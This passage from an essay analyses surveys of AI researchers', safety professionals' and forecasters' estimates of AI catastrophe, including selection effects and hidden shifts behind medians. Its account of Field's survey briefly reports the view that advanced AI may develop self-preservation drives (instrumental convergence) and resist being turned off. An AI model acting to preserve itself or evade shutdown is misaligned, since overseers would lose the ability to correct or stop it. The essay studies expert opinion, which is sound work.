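A different explanation for slow updating is that many AI researchers have never looked closely at the arguments about risk. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people, mostly academics. Field e-mailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% took part.

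Their answers fell into two patterns. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

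Those in the first camp knew less about AI safety research. One of its basic ideas is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things as a means to those goals, such as their own survival. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another basic idea is scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew that idea well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

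If unfamiliarity keeps estimates low, a flat median might only mean that most researchers had not yet thought the matter through. Field's data give limited support for this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Given sampling error, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly zero.

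A few safety researchers may have produced much of the link with familiarity. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. That difference alone would give a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated. Safety researchers also know the jargon far better, so the link could largely disappear without them.

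It is also unclear whether reading about AI safety makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to read about it. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, the researchers who had thought least about the subject had the same median estimate as everyone else.

Field also tried to change people's minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. This is weak evidence that experts resist new arguments, because only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of whether years of evidence would persuade someone.

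The two camps are also closer than their labels suggest. While 43% said that catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. The 77% may be too high, because worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. A commenter on a post by AI Impacts considered a case in which they were three times as likely to answer a survey. The same assumption would reduce Field's 77% to about 53%.

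### People who work on AI safety

People who work professionally on AI risk give far higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers who were due to attend a summit on existential risks gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

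The 25% figure covers extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, not only AI, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. Several respondents distinguished sharply between the two outcomes. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely.

The larger problem is selection. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 100 put the risk at 30% and 900 put it at 2%. If a fifth of the worried ones go into safety work but only one in 50 of the others do, the safety field gets 20 worried people and 18 unworried ones. Its median is 30%, while the median of all the researchers is 2%, even though the safety researchers know nothing that the others don't. The organisers of an invitation-only summit select again when they choose whom to invite. The laboratory staff whose warnings spread in 2026 had selected themselves much as safety researchers do.

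Because of this selection, high estimates among these people are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Comparing their estimates with earlier surveys of the same community is a better way to tell. The selection doesn't prove them wrong, since those who study a danger may understand it best.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before May 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
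| May 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Comparing the first and last rows suggests that alarm more than doubled, but comparing the last two suggests that it eased. The two early surveys, which went to several of the same organisations, differ from each other more than either differs from the 2026 survey.

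Part of that early difference came from who answered. In the May 2021 survey, 5 of the 27 people who named an employer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff were among the most pessimistic in the field, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. Those five had a median of 70%. The answer options may also have mattered, because the survey with the lower median offered 14 choices below 10% and only two above 90%. With effects this large, the three surveys can't show whether safety researchers became more or less worried between 2021 and 2026.

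### Movement that a median would miss

A median changes only when people cross it. Suppose 40 experts put the risk at 2%, 20 at 5% and 40 at 15%. Over three years, the first group drops to 0.5% and the last rises to 40%. Eighty of the 100 experts have changed their minds, and the mean has risen from 7.8% to 17.2%, but the median is still 5%.

If Field's two camps had moved apart in this way, a survey's medians alone would not have shown it. However, the camps are patterns in how answers go together, and most people may hold a mixture of both views. A single survey also can't show whether the camps moved over time.

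Only the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 published enough detail about the same risk questions to check whether medians hid movement. They did, but the movement was towards less alarm about extremely bad outcomes, and the answers on extinction or disempowerment were no more spread out in 2023 than in 2022. The published distributions therefore show no growing group of alarmed researchers behind the steady 5% median up to October 2023. There are no later distributions to compare.

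When LEAP repeated its question about AI's importance, the experts' average rose slightly, but the share who thought AI was most likely to be "a technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. A summary of their beliefs about risk could easily have left out a similar shift.

A low median can also hide a large minority with quite different expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for a hard programming test, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on it by 2030.

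Medians can also hide disagreement about causes. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to assume that AI had caused a catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be responsible. The medians were all between 10% and 12.5%, even though 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less and they disagreed about which. Researchers could completely change their views about how AI might cause a catastrophe while their overall estimate of its likelihood stayed the same.

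### Does surprise about AI's abilities say anything about catastrophe?

Sceptics reply that when an AI wins mathematics medals sooner than expected, it shows only that it is good at mathematics. Forecasters who got the date wrong, they argue, were not necessarily wrong about whether AI will kill people.

The reply fits some people well, such as the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, who already expected very powerful AI this century and still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Their low estimate evidently didn't depend on AI staying weak, so the tripling in the earlier example would not apply to them.

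People who expect AI to have a larger impact don't always expect a worse one. LEAP's superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact the most, yet in spring 2026 about 70% of them expected its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Even among the safety leaders surveyed that February, those who expected AGI sooner gave only slightly higher risk estimates. The correlation was −0.25, so expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in the estimates.

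But the reply doesn't hold in general, because some abilities are dangerous in themselves. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had said that AI would not cross one critical threshold before 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. Experts who had linked the danger to that ability could hardly call its early arrival irrelevant.

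The AI Digest forecasters made a similar mistake. They predicted most benchmark scores well, but their median forecast was only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" during 2025. Epoch AI reports that models reached that level, and that many of the forecasters had not expected AI to be much help to people without expertise.

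Even a large change in the estimated risk from one danger may change the total only modestly. If an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and one percentage point of that comes from engineered epidemics, tripling the epidemic estimate brings the total to about 7%.

How much experts should have moved therefore depends on why their estimates were low. For those who already expected powerful AI but trusted people to control it, the relevant evidence was about control, which a mathematics medal doesn't provide. The surveys of AI researchers report how many people gave each probability, but not which of these reasons they had.
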